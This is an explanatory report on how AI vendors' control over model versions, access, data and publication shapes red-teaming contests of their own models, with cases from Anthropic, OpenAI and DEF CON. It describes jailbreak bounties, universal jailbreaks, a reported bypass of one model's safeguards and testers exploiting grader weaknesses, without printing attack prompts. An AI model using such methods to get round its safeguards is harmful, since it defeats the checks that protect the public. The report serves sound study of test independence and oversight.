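# Independence problems when AI companies host or supply the events that test their own models

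## What makes a test independent, and how a vendor's control can distort it

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. With AI, this usually means trying to get a chatbot or an AI agent to do something its maker has forbidden. AI companies red-team their own models before release, and they also hire specialists, offer prize money to the public and let government institutes run tests under agreement. In most of these cases, the company that built the model (the vendor) also decides much of how the test runs, including which version the testers get, what they may do with it, who keeps the results and how much of them the public sees. A test conducted honestly at every step can therefore still mislead, because the party with the most to lose from a bad result set its conditions.

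*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the 1960s, when US forces used it for the side that played the Soviet Union. Computer security later adopted it for teams that imitate an attacker. The meaning is looser in AI, and practitioners at a December 2024 workshop held by CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, agreed that the field had no best practices yet. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". The official definition therefore assumed from the start that the vendor would often be involved. Feffer and colleagues point out that it left open who else should take part, what resources they should have and how they should report their findings.

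### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. Customers buy a larger system, which consists of the model, the hidden instructions that steer it and the filters that check its inputs and outputs. The training and filters meant to stop harmful output are called guardrails. In testing, a "model version" means the whole system, and a change to any part of it can change the test result.

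Two products that Anthropic launched in June 2026 show how much a test result can depend on which version of a model the vendor supplies. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had the same underlying model. Fable, for general use, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a request concerned hacking, and in most cases when it concerned biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered instead. Mythos, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies, had the hacking safeguards lifted. Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, in tests where nobody tried to get round the filters. It also described Mythos as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Both statements can be true because testing Fable on hacking measured the filters, while testing Mythos measured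 the underlying model's abilities.

Such differences are not visible in a product's name. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff of the large vendors. The vendors said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version and how the user reached it, because the name "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, used on a website, through a programming interface or inside another firm's product. Most of the reporting forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to a free-text box. News stories that a company's model "passed" a red-team exercise usually omit these details too.

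### What a clean result is worth

A single reproducible failure in red-teaming proves that a model has a weakness, but a clean result does not prove that it has none. A clean result covers only the prompts that the testers tried, in the time they had, on the version they were given. Model responses also vary randomly, so a prompt that fails to expose a weakness today may succeed on the next attempt. CSET warns that people often treat an indicator of possible failure as a guarantee of safety. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore a lower bound on the worst the system can do, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts it.

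In Anthropic's outside bounty programme for Fable 5, testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats all of the model's guardrails, and found none. The UK government's AI Security Institute then made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic published both results and said that preventing such methods completely is probably impossible. If it had published only the first result, its account would have been accurate but would have left readers too confident in the guardrails.

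How testers spend their time also affects what a test covers. Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found that crowds of testers with limited time kept returning to the kinds of failure that were easy to produce. Harder ones could go entirely untested. A long list of findings from such an event may cover one part of the system well and the rest not at all.

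### First, second and third parties

First-party testing is done by the vendor itself. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, described its weakness at an October 2024 workshop: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Second-party testing is done by someone the vendor hires, and third-party testing by someone independent of the vendor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) applies "third-party" only to organisations that have no contract with the developer.

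Everyday usage of "third party" is much less strict. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that some people apply the term even to a consultant hired by the audited company. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that, at the same October workshop, OpenAI's head of red-teaming gave three examples of third-party evaluation at the company: a network of outside red-teamers that OpenAI recruits, partnerships with specialists such as government AI safety institutes, and outside research, some of it funded by OpenAI. Under the strict definition, the first looks like second-party testing. The institutes are harder to classify because OpenAI does not employ them but does choose whether to give them access.

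There is a real trade-off underneath the labels. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, observe that auditors with a contract often owe both their selection and their pay to the company they audit, while auditors without one struggle to get the information a thorough investigation needs and risk retaliation when they publish. Most of the events that companies host or supply are attempts to get some of the outsider's credibility together with some of the insider's access. The host, meaning the body that runs the event, varies:

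- The vendor can run the test itself, often on a commercial bounty platform. OpenAI has used Bugcrowd for this and Anthropic has used HackerOne. The platform handles the reports, and the vendor writes the rules on what counts.
- An intermediary can run a contest with vendors' money. The testers then deal with a separate firm, whose customers are the companies under test.
- A nonprofit can run the event with models that vendors supply, as at the public challenges at DEF CON, a large hacker conference.
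- A government can run it. National AI safety institutes have published three joint testing exercises since November 2024.
- The vendor can invite testers in, usually before a release. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

### The four controls

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading AI companies largely dictate what testers assess, who tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. Evaluators, including Kalkar and colleagues, wrote much of this literature and stand to gain from wider access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the vendors' industry body, describes a smaller role for outsiders, in which the companies'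 internal teams assess the risks and third parties may, where appropriate, confirm the findings, add some independence of method or supply missing expertise. The two sides disagree mainly about how much say outsiders should have. Neither disputes that vendors now have most of the say, through four controls.

A vendor that controls the model version chooses exactly which system is tested. If it submits a build with stricter filters than its customers have, it will see fewer failures. If it replaces the build soon after the test, the public is left with a finding about a product nobody uses any more. Such mismatches can also be unintentional. Brundage and colleagues list two routine problems for outside testers: companies update a model in the middle of an evaluation, and overloaded providers switch to a weaker or compressed model without notice. The weaker model may look safer because it is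 less able to do the harmful task. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that a finding should hold only for the version tested, and that an updated version needs a new review.

Access terms set how long and how deeply testers may use the model, within what legal limits and under what secrecy. Tight terms produce false negatives, in which testers miss real dangers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When testers have only the public product, guardrails can also hide what the underlying model is able to do, and usage caps may leave too few trials for a statistically sound result. Generous terms can distort a test too. A company being tested on whether it notices and stops abusive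 customers should not know which accounts belong to the testers, a point that Brundage and colleagues make about special treatment in general.

Whoever owns a test's data keeps the prompts, transcripts and scores. A vendor that holds them can train its next model on the test questions, and the next score will then rise whether or not the underlying weakness has been fixed. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on this data. Outsiders who cannot see the records also cannot check whether the judges scored them fairly. The records can be made public, as the full set of 38,961 attempted attacks was after an early test of Claude, one of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied.

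Control over publication means deciding what comes out and when, and includes editorial control, the power to approve, cut or delay what the testers write. It creates selection bias when each published report is accurate but the set of published reports is not representative. Timing also matters, because a bad finding published after a launch can no longer affect the decision to launch. In three of Feffer and colleagues' six cases, the public saw no specific examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found. The six cases had no common standard for what to disclose.

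All four depend on who selects and pays the tester. A vendor can sincerely prefer evaluators whose methods it finds technically reasonable and still end up with lenient ones. Evaluators know that access to the next model depends on a good relationship with the vendor, and Brundage and colleagues argue that this puts implicit pressure on them to soften their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may start rubber-stamping, as happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Their evidence comes mostly from other industries, and they do not recommend a particular way to pay for AI audits because so few studies compare the alternatives. Researchers have measured how sponsorship affects published results in medicine, but its effect on AI testing is still inferred from incentives.

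### Who designs the test and who owns the machinery

Writing its own test may not be enough to make an outside group independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) explains why by distinguishing design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what counts as harm, which tasks to set, how to score them and what to conclude. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test depends on. The paper defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. Evaluators must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and continue testing over time.

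One analysis covers twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa and the three joint exercises of the government institutes. In a July 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, ran most of the tests and did most of the analysis, and the records show no case of Kenya running a model. Canada, a rich country, also has no documented run in any of the three exercises, so money alone does not explain the pattern. The documents do not show whether either country chose its role. Among the African projects, those whose teams controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence. Only two projects had a high level of independence, and their teams controlled both the design and the infrastructure.

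Twelve projects are thin evidence for a general law, and Adan and colleagues concede that their definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat tests, which builds in part of the result. Their distinction is still useful because it considers whether the giver can withdraw a resource at will. They treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, since the giver cannot take it back at will, and free credits from an AI provider as only partly so. By that standard, a nonprofit that writes every task for a public contest but runs them on models that vendors lend for the weekend has full authority over the design and very little control over the resources it needs to run and repeat the tests. The vendors can affect the contest without interfering with the questions, by changing the model, limiting its use or declining to come back next year.

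### An invented example with 100 models

An example with invented numbers shows how much these controls could matter. Suppose outside testers examine 100 models, of which 30 have a serious flaw. A good test finds the flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, so it catches 24 of the 30 and misses 6. The 70 sound models also pass, so 6 of the 76 models that pass are flawed. A model that passes therefore has a 7.9% chance of having a serious flaw, down from 30% before the test.

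If the vendors' choice of version or access terms halves the detection rate to 40%, the test catches 12 flawed models and misses 18. Of the 88 models with clean results, 18 (20.5%) are flawed. A clean result is now much weaker evidence that a model is sound, even though the testers have made no mistakes and every report is true. In general, if a share *p* of models is flawed and the test detects a share *d* of those, the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). As *d* falls towards zero, this chance rises towards *p*, the chance that an untested model is flawed.

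In the last case, detection is back at 80%, but half of the 24 bad reports go unpublished. Readers see 76 clean reports and 12 bad ones, and conclude that 13.6% of the models failed, when 24% did. A clean report is as reliable as in the first case, with a 7.9% chance that the model is flawed. The risk is to readers who treat a missing report as a pass. Of the 88 models with no published bad report, 18 are flawed, the same number as if the test had detected half as many flaws.

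| Situation | Flawed models the test catches | Bad reports the public sees | Models with no public bad report | Flawed models among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, everything published | 24 | 24 | 76 | 6 (7.9%) |
| Version or terms halve detection | 12 | 12 | 88 | 18 (20.5%) |
| Good test, half the bad reports withheld | 24 | 12 | 88 | 18 (20.5%) |

Outside readers see 12 bad reports in both the second and third situations. They also cannot tell that 12 more reports are missing unless the testers preregistered their work, meaning they publicly recorded each test and its plan before it began. With a register, anyone could count 100 tests and 88 results and ask about the difference. Some tests go missing for ordinary reasons, such as a cancelled product, so a gap is only a reason to ask.

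Preregistration helps less with weak detection. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they need before testing starts, and to justify later changes. Readers could then see that the terms were tight, but they still wouldn't know the detection rate, which they need to tell whether a real clean result is closer to the 7.9% or the 20.5%.

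### Why vendors want control

Vendors have good reasons for some of this control, including protecting trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that even partial access to a model's internal workings can let an evaluator infer its size and architecture, and that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, which may be scarce just before a release.

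Unfixed flaws are another reason to keep findings private. A company that learns how to defeat its own guardrails has a fair claim to some time before the method becomes public, as has long been the practice in software security. Some findings stay dangerous even after a repair. An evaluator who has studied the filters closely knows where they are weak, and a detailed report on how a model could assist with a biological weapon would be useful to someone trying to make one, whatever the vendor did next. Feffer and colleagues found that the specifics of exercises on national security topics were kept private on these grounds. CSET, which wants more openness, also accepts that publishing how a company looks for vulnerabilities carries a security risk.

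Charnock and colleagues think safeguards familiar from other industries can probably handle most of these risks: confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, reading rooms on company premises, and software that lets evaluators run deep tests without taking a copy of the model. Kalkar and colleagues accept similar protections, provided these never let a company choose to suppress a material finding.

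Different reasons for vendor control justify different restrictions. Trade secrecy justifies limiting who sees the model's internals, but has little bearing on whether the public may learn which version the testers had. An unfixed flaw justifies delaying publication, with an end date. Danger to the public justifies leaving out the method. In rare cases it might also justify withholding the result, if knowing that a named product has a certain kind of flaw would send attackers looking for it. None of these reasons requires a vendor to conceal that a test took place, what its terms were, or who paid for it.

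## Contests run by the company itself: Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak challenge and OpenAI's bounties

An AI company has the most control over a test when it runs the contest itself. It picks the model version, writes the questions, decides who may enter, scores the answers and summarizes the result. Anthropic has run such contests since 2024 and OpenAI since 2025, mostly to find out whether outsiders can get a model to give detailed help with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic has published far more about its contests, so it is easier to see how each of its choices affected the result.

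### The private bounty on a prototype

In the summer of 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for defeating an unreleased safety system, in a programme it ran through HackerOne. The system used one classifier to check what the user typed and another to check the model's answer as it appeared.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic staff, reports the results. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, chosen for their experience, free time and "demonstrated ethical judgment", and about 183 took an active part. They had to find a single method that made the model answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well. Testers sent in 113 reports, and none passed on all ten questions. Anthropic paid $95,000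 for partial successes.

Anthropic could not have sold the prototype, because its filters refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. A filter that refused everything would have done even better in the contest. Sharma and colleagues disclose the 44% figure and call such refusal rates impractical, but their abstract leaves it out and reports instead that a later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The abstract calls the contest system "early" and the later one "enhanced", but a hurried reader could easily think that one system had both survived thousands of hours of attack and refused almost nothing extra. At that point, only automated tests supported the claims for the later version.

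Anthropic also had to decide whether to count one report that seemed to answer all ten questions. It traced the success to a mistake in how it had set up the service, which let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Leaving the report out makes sense in a paper about the filter, but less sense in an assessment of the whole system, since a real attacker would have received the text anyway. Sharma and colleagues describe the case in a footnote, so readers can judge for themselves.

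Some of Anthropic's other choices made its result look weaker. It told testers how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit after learning which answers had passed. It also summarised their effort as "over 3,000 hours", near the bottom of its estimated range of 3,242 to 7,417.

### Eight levels in seven days

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two.

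Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It called another "borderline", partly because the method needed substantial changes for some of the questions. The remaining two did not meet the definition in the contest guidelines. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that they used several separate jailbreaks.

The contest began without prizes. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* quoted a critic who accused the company of "having the community do your work for you with no reward". On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later paid the other two winners too, bringing the total to $55,000. All four successes came after Anthropic offered the prizes,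 but testers had also had more time by then, and the published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

Claude graded the submissions by comparing each answer with one from an internal model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% at level four. Anthropic reported that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one level short of the end, where an error could most easily have changed the number of winners. It did this using its own records, and its post gives the error rates but no transcripts.

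### How the definition of success makes the headline

Anthropic wrote that the system "resisted jailbreaking attempts for five of the planned seven days". It could just as accurately have written that outsiders broke the system within a week. The claim also holds only if a jailbreak means a full pass, because 339 people got past the filters on at least the first question. Anthropic also gives 339 as the number of participants, so that count apparently leaves out everyone who failed the first question.

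| Rule for success | Who met it |
|---|---|
| Private bounty: one report answers all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | Nobody |
| Private bounty: one report answers more than six of the ten in at least half the detail | Nine reports |
| Private bounty: one report answers more than five of the ten in full detail | Nobody |
| Public challenge: pass the first level | 339 people |
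| Public challenge: pass all eight levels by any means | Four participants or teams |
| Public challenge: pass all eight with a method that Anthropic accepts as universal | One team |

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the all-or-nothing target when Anthropic announced the private bounty's result. He argued that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown "concerning gaps" in the protection.

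Sharma and colleagues have a serious reason for their target. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a method that fails on several questions leaves the novice stuck. This argument is weaker for a trained attacker, who may need help with only one or two steps. Sharma and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring testers had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grader, which suggests that some of the nine partial successes were less dangerous than their scores indicate.

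The choice of questions matters as much as the pass mark. In the private bounty, only four reports got the model to answer the hardest question, while more than 30 got it to answer the easiest. When winning requires getting answers to every question, the hardest one largely determines whether anybody wins. A vendor could therefore make a "nobody passed" result much more likely by adding one very difficult question, without changing the model. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but an outsider would need to see the questions and the results for each one to rule it out.

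### Anthropic's later rounds

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only round, with rewards of up to $25,000, to test unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then moved the testers to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four versions of the filters, each tested by people. On the oldest version, after an average of 27 hours' work, testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found no such jailbreak in about 1,736 hours on the newest version, which refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

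Testers in the bounty for an intermediate version also found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether the system had resisted universal jailbreaks therefore depended on which testers one counted.

The companies' definitions also shift. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, but their headline result is that no attack answered all eight questions. One attack on the newest version answered at least six of the eight in half the detail, which arguably meets their own definition.

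The comparison also rests on few successful attacks. Testers found 13 serious attacks in 695,000 queries on the oldest version and one in 198,000 on the newest. If the newest version were no better than the oldest, testers would find about 3.7 on average in that many queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation treats successes as independent random events, which is a simplification. The newest version is probably stronger, but the contest alone does not prove it.

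The 2026 bounty for Claude Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in about 100,000 attempts, but it did produce two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, SC Media reported from the model's system card. Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit the flaw. The government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

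Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classed the Amazon finding as a minor jailbreak, mainly because every other model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. In June of that year, Anthropic also rejected another researcher's claim. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that, according to the company, some of the outputs had not come from Fable and the rest contained only public information. Both replies may well be right, but in each case Anthropic decided what counted as breaking its own model.

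Anthropic has since tried to set the definition in advance. In July 2026 it published a draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each jailbreak gets points for how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level, however cleverly it gets past the filters. Assessors may raise a calculated level but never lower it, which makes it harder to play down a bad finding afterwards. Anthropic still reviews the reports that researchers submit about Fable through HackerOne, so it also does the initial scoring.

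### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's contests involved a similar task but had stricter secrecy rules. In July 2025, OpenAI invited applications from biology and security specialists to find one prompt that would make its system answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety (OpenAI, 2025). It vetted the applicants and also invited testers it already trusted. It offered $25,000 to the first to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. All participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

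| Round | What a tester had to do | Top prize |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Answer ten questions with one prompt in a fresh chat | $25,000 |
| September 2025, GPT-5 | The same, without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026, GPT-5.5 | Answer five questions with one prompt in a fresh chat, without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
| From July 2026, GPT-5.6 onwards | Defeat a "predefined biosafety challenge" with a universal jailbreak | $50,000 |

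Small changes in the wording of these rules can change who wins. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added a rule that the prompt must not set off moderation. OpenAI can defend this, since it could act against a real attacker whom its systems noticed. But a prompt that obtained all ten answers and set off moderation would have met the published test in July and failed it in September. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) then cut the number of questions to five, which probably made a full pass easier, and no longer listed the prize for using several prompts. The number of winners in one round would therefore not be comparable with the number in the next.

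The choice of product narrows the test further. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* notes that the GPT-5.5 round covered the model only in Codex Desktop, an app for programmers. Finding no flaws there would reveal little about the same model with different filters.

OpenAI (2026) most recently changed the terms on 9 July 2026, when it made the contest a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward. The company still has discretion over awards for partial success. It did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won before. A company might double a prize because nobody has claimed it, or because somebody has and it wants to find the next flaw sooner. Testers who know whether anyone had won have signed an agreement not to disclose it. OpenAI promises to tell its researchers about future changes of scope, so the public may not learn which models the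 programme covers.

Not all of OpenAI's testing is secret. In March 2026 it opened a public bounty for reports of safety problems and abuse across its products (OpenAI, 2026). It also runs an ordinary software bounty, whose top payout has since risen to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026).

### The gpt-oss challenge and downloadable weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, and run the models without the company's help. The same day, OpenAI opened a red-teaming contest for the smaller model on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, with a prize fund of $500,000. Infosecurity Magazine noted that this model could run on most laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory. The contest drew more than 5,900 participants in over 600 teams, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge*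 (2025) by MCML, a German research centre whose team did well.

Because testers had downloaded the weights, OpenAI could not swap the model for a safer one during the contest, limit their queries, watch their chats or close their accounts. Another researcher can run the same file years later to check whether a reported flaw is real. With a hosted model, the vendor can make that check impossible by retiring the version.

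Publication was also more open than in the biology programme, whose members needed OpenAI's permission to present their work. The event listing *Red‑Teaming Challenge* asked each team to submit up to five distinct issues, with reports that others could reproduce, and to upload the findings as datasets. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by a participant, ndurner, says that prize-winning teams presented their work at a closing symposium. Three of the seven judges came from OpenAI, and the others included researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

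OpenAI still chose the model and the prize criteria. Weedon (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the challenge emphasized "novel" vulnerabilities. A well-known flaw that still works earns nothing under such a rule, so the list of winners does not rank the model's most serious problems. The findings also concern the model without ChatGPT's filters, which are not included in the download, so they do not show how well those filters work.

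Openness has a drawback that helps explain why OpenAI does not run its biology contests this way. A company can repair a hosted model after a tester reports a flaw, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It therefore has to look for the worst dangers before it releases an open model. OpenAI did so by retraining the larger model towards harmful uses, and concluded that existing open models already came close to the retrained version on most of its biological tests.

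### What a company's own contest can establish

Company contests find real flaws quickly. Four entrants completed Anthropic's public challenge within a week, and its private bounty exposed a mistake in the service and weaknesses in the grader. Paying testers also gives them a reason to report a method instead of selling or posting it, although the pay is uneven. Anthropic's two early contests paid an average of roughly $20 and $15 per estimated hour, and in the public challenge all the money went to the four winners. Companies can easily justify keeping successful prompts private when those prompts yield instructions for a chemical weapon.

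Anthropic also published embarrassing results. On the first day of the public challenge, it promised to announce any successful jailbreaks, which made a bad result harder to hide. Three days after the challenge closed, it reported that outsiders had beaten the system.

A successful jailbreak in a company-run contest is strong evidence of a weakness, because the company has good reason to reject doubtful claims. When Anthropic accepts that a team found a universal jailbreak, readers can safely believe that the tested version had that weakness, though the version on sale may not have it.

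A clean result, in which testers find no universal jailbreak, deserves much less weight. The public challenge produced one accepted universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. The test of Anthropic's newest filters in the January 2026 paper lasted 1,736 hours. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random at the earlier rate, a test of that length would find none about 63% of the time. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single success and the two contests used different testers and questions. But it suggests that a system no stronger than the one in the February 2025 demonstration could often have produced the same clean result.

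When a company publishes no results, as with OpenAI's biology programme, outsiders learn that it is looking for flaws and how much it will pay for them. This is some evidence of effort but doesn't show whether the guardrails work.

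## The DEF CON public challenges of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic and OpenAI held all four controls in the contests they ran themselves. In August 2023, three outside groups hosted a much larger event with models from eight vendors at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The hosts were AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists; SeedAI, a nonprofit that promotes wider access to AI; and Humane Intelligence, which led the design of the tasks. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, built the testing platform.

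The White House backed the event, which the hosts called the Generative Red Team Challenge. Its *Fact Sheet* (2023) described the event as an "independent exercise" and stressed the value of testing models "independent of government or the companies that have developed them", but both the government and the companies helped design it. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, wrote that the White House science office had given the hosts technical help with the design. In the hosts' announcement of the turnout, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, Rumman Chowdhury said that Humane Intelligence had led the design "in equal partnership with the LLM companies, White House, and civil society organizations". The vendors therefore helped write the questions for a test of their own models, although they shared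 that power with others.

### Eight systems of different kinds

AI Village (2023) announced that Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI had agreed by May 2023 to provide models. Cohere and Meta joined before August. The main account of the results is a *Transparency Report* by Storchan, Kumar and colleagues, summarized in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). They wrote that some vendors provided research models with little safety training, while others provided models with extra safety layers, which were much closer to finished products.

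Storchan and colleagues added that this mixture largely matched what users could get at the time. That is a fair defence of an event meant to show how chatbots in general go wrong, but the mixture makes the overall numbers hard to interpret. Participants held 17,469 conversations with the models, and judges accepted 2,702 of them (15.5%) as successful attacks. That rate could come from eight systems of similar strength, or from four that failed in 25% of conversations and four that failed in 6%, if all eight had equal traffic. In the second case, the average would not describe any of the systems.

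### Fifty minutes on a supplied laptop

The hosts set out the terms of access a week beforehand in Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*. All participants worked in 50-minute sessions on Chromebooks with no open internet connection, only a local copy of Wikipedia for checking facts, and could queue again as often as they liked. In two and a half days, 2,244 people took part, including 220 community college students from 18 states.

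Participants earned points for tasks chosen from a list of 21. The tasks followed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of five principles. Some concerned security, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Others involved getting it to give false or prejudiced answers, such as inventing a landmark or claiming that some groups of people are worth less than others. A panel, which the hosts described as independent, judged the submissions. The three top scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500, donated by NVIDIA, one of the vendors whose models were being tested.

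These terms suited a crowd of beginners and gave everyone the same chance, but they left little room for automated tools or attacks that take days to develop. They also spread effort unevenly across the tasks. According to the hosts' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, while only 191 went to a task on overcorrection, where a model answers similar questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently. Feffer and colleagues saw the same drift towards easy failures in their six cases. Here the points system and the time limit probably strengthened it, since a participant with 50 minutes has little reason to spend them on the task where a failure is hardest to prove.

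### Data with the names removed

The platform recorded every prompt and answer. The hosts promised to remove obvious signs of which model had produced an answer, and the conversations Storchan and colleagues analysed carried no vendor labels. The vendors were to receive the data to improve their models, Mislove wrote, while the hosts only hoped to open it to approved researchers later. A vendor that serves a model from its own computers also sees the prompts as they arrive, so each company could presumably study its own model's failures long before outsiders saw any of the data.

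The hosts published this timetable for everyone else:

| Planned date | What was due |
|---|---|
| Mid- to late September 2023 | Data, without model names, for researchers who accept the conditions |
| October 2023 | A first paper, on how the event put the White House blueprint into practice |
| 10 January 2024 | Last day for stakeholders to review the researchers' papers |
| 10 February 2024 | End of the embargo on those papers |
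| 15 February 2024 | Last day for researchers to delete all copies of the data |
| February 2024 | Transparency report, "in collaboration with the partner companies" |
| August 2024 | Full dataset for the public |

Under this plan, researchers would have had to delete the data behind a paper five days after publishing it. Anyone who challenged a result after that would have had to wait until August for an answer. The hosts could defend a review period for the first papers, because the conversations might contain personal details or flaws that vendors had not yet fixed. The deletion rule is harder to explain on those grounds, since the hosts planned to publish the full dataset six months later.

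In practice the data came out sooner. Humane Intelligence had already put the conversations in an online repository by the time the transparency report appeared, somewhat late, in spring 2024. Storchan and colleagues called the dataset "semi-public".

Early access to the records would have helped outsiders check basic figures. The hosts' slides give the share of submissions accepted as 45.39%, but the totals on the same slide (2,702 out of 6,384) give 42.3%. They also give an average of 3.82 conversations per participant, when the totals imply 7.8. These discrepancies may have ordinary explanations, such as submissions that judges had not yet graded, and neither figure matters much. But for months nobody outside the project and its approved researchers could have found out which numbers were right.

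### What anonymity prevented, and what it made possible

Without vendor labels, readers could learn that chatbots reveal hidden numbers or invent laws, but not whether one company's chatbot did so more often than another's. A researcher might guess a model's maker from its style, but a guess would hardly support a public claim about a named company.

Even with labels, readers could not have compared the models reliably on every task. If the conversations on overcorrection were spread evenly, each model had about 24. Two models that both truly fail in 15% of conversations could then differ by up to about 20 percentage points through chance alone. On the credit card task, with about 294 conversations per model, that margin shrinks to about 6 points. Labels would therefore have allowed useful comparisons on the popular tasks, provided that readers also knew which systems had extra safety layers.

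Outsiders also could not check whether a company had fixed anything. They would need to know which company's system had failed and which version it was, then try the same prompts on its successor. The public dataset includes the prompts but does not identify the company or the version. Because it also omits the companies' protections, nobody except perhaps the companies can use it to understand how well those protections worked. Mislove had written that the data would help researchers do this.

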